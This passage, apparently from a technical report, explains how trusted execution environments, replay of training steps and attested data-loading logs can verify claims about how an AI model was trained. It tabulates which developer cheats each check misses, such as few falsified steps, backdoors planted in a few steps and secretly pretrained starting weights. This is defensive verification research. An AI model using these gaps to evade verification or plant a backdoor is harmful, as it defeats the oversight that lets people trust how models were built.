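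The experiments were also small. The overhead figures are for training about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. Even at that scale, storing the state after every step would have taken 90.6 tebibytes for a million steps. Storing it every 2,000 steps reduced this to 46.5 gibibytes. The committee also has to see the data, which a developer with confidential or licensed text may not be able to allow.

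### A TEE that rechecks the GPU

A developer can have a TEE replay the training steps instead of showing the data to a committee. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) uses this method to check claims of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a finished model. Training code usually achieves differential privacy by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the sum. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a developer has a motive to leave it out and claim it was added.

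In their system, a TEE on the processor holds the random seeds, the weights and the optimizer state, while an ordinary GPU computes the gradients. The TEE adds the noise and updates the weights, so false data can influence the weights only through a false gradient. The TEE recomputes each gradient from the same batch with a probability of 10%. It makes this random choice secretly after receiving the gradient, so the GPU has no access to the choice while computing the gradient.

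The TEE's and the GPU's results also differ slightly on honest steps. The difference is tiny on most steps but about ten times as large on a few. A limit loose enough to let honest runs continue would also let a dishonest GPU push the model a little on every step. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the differences on the steps they check and stop the run when the total exceeds a budget. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE recomputes the gradient with 64-bit numbers before deciding, and it allows only a limited number of such cases. For their GPT-2 experiments, they calculate that a run has at most a 5% chance of passing if the tolerated deviations add up to more than 9.5 times the maximum gradient length.

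The chance of detecting larger deviations follows the usual formula. If the TEE rechecks 10% of steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching a GPU that falsifies 50 steps. Ge and colleagues consider fewer than 50 falsified steps tolerable, because in their tests even 50 well-placed falsifications improved most models by less than one percentage point, and none by much more than two. They also measured no additional leakage about which records the model had trained on.

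This threshold makes sense for a company that cheats to get a more accurate model, but it should not apply to a developer that wants to plant a backdoor, because that may need only a few steps. Even for privacy, the theoretical worst case is much worse than the test results. If the trainer used all its falsified steps on one person's record, that person's privacy guarantee could weaken by a factor of hundreds.

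The system added 4.4% to 14.9% to the time needed to fine-tune two language models, each with fewer than 400 million parameters. Training them entirely inside the TEE took eight to nine times as long as on the GPU. Developers with older GPUs can use attestation this way, but the approach would not work for the large run because the processor would need days to recompute a single batch.

### Combining replay with an attested log

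Replay and an attested loader can each detect several kinds of cheating that the other cannot. The table is for a setup in which only the loader runs in a TEE, the verifier replays 1% of steps chosen independently, and the overfitting test covers every segment.

| What the developer does | Loading log | Overfitting test | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites one committed document on the disk | Detected when the loader reads it | Missed | Detected 1% of the time |
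| Discards all delivered batches and trains on other data | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Adds a few undeclared documents in each of 250 steps | Missed | Missed | Detected 92% of the time |
| Adds undeclared documents in one step | Missed | Missed | Detected 1% of the time |
| Starts from secretly trained weights | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The starting weights need a known history because of the case in the last row. That known history is one of the premises that link a log to a finished model. Replay helps with most of the other cases. It would expose a false gradient from an unattested machine, text hidden in the loader's code, or a learning rate different from the declared one, if the verifier happens to select a step that it affected. Replay also works if the developer has stolen the loader's signing key.

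The log in turn makes replay more reliable. A verifier needs to know which batch belongs to each step, and a developer that can name the batches after the run may look for data that happens to fit the weights. If the loader sent its log heads to the verifier during the run, the developer can no longer choose the batches afterwards. The log also narrows down the cause of a failed replay. If the batch hash matches the committed documents but the weights still differ, the cause is the training program, the hardware or an undeclared input rather than the loading.

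Attestation can also keep the data private during a replay. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see all of the data and weights. To limit leaks, they suggest using a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. An attested replay program could instead read the batches inside a TEE and report only whether the results matched.

They also propose a way to reduce the computation for a verifier without a large cluster. The developer retrains a disputed segment on its own machines and saves checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments and repeats the request until the remaining piece is small enough to check independently. If each round divides the segment by ten, 1,000 steps shrink to a single step after three rounds. Each choice then leaves nine tenths of the remaining steps unchecked, so the method works best when comparing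 checkpoints already points to the suspicious part.

A developer that defeats the hardware and confines its undeclared data to a few steps would probably escape all of these checks. The chance of catching a single falsified step equals the share of steps replayed, so the verifier would have to repeat half of the training run to catch it half the time.
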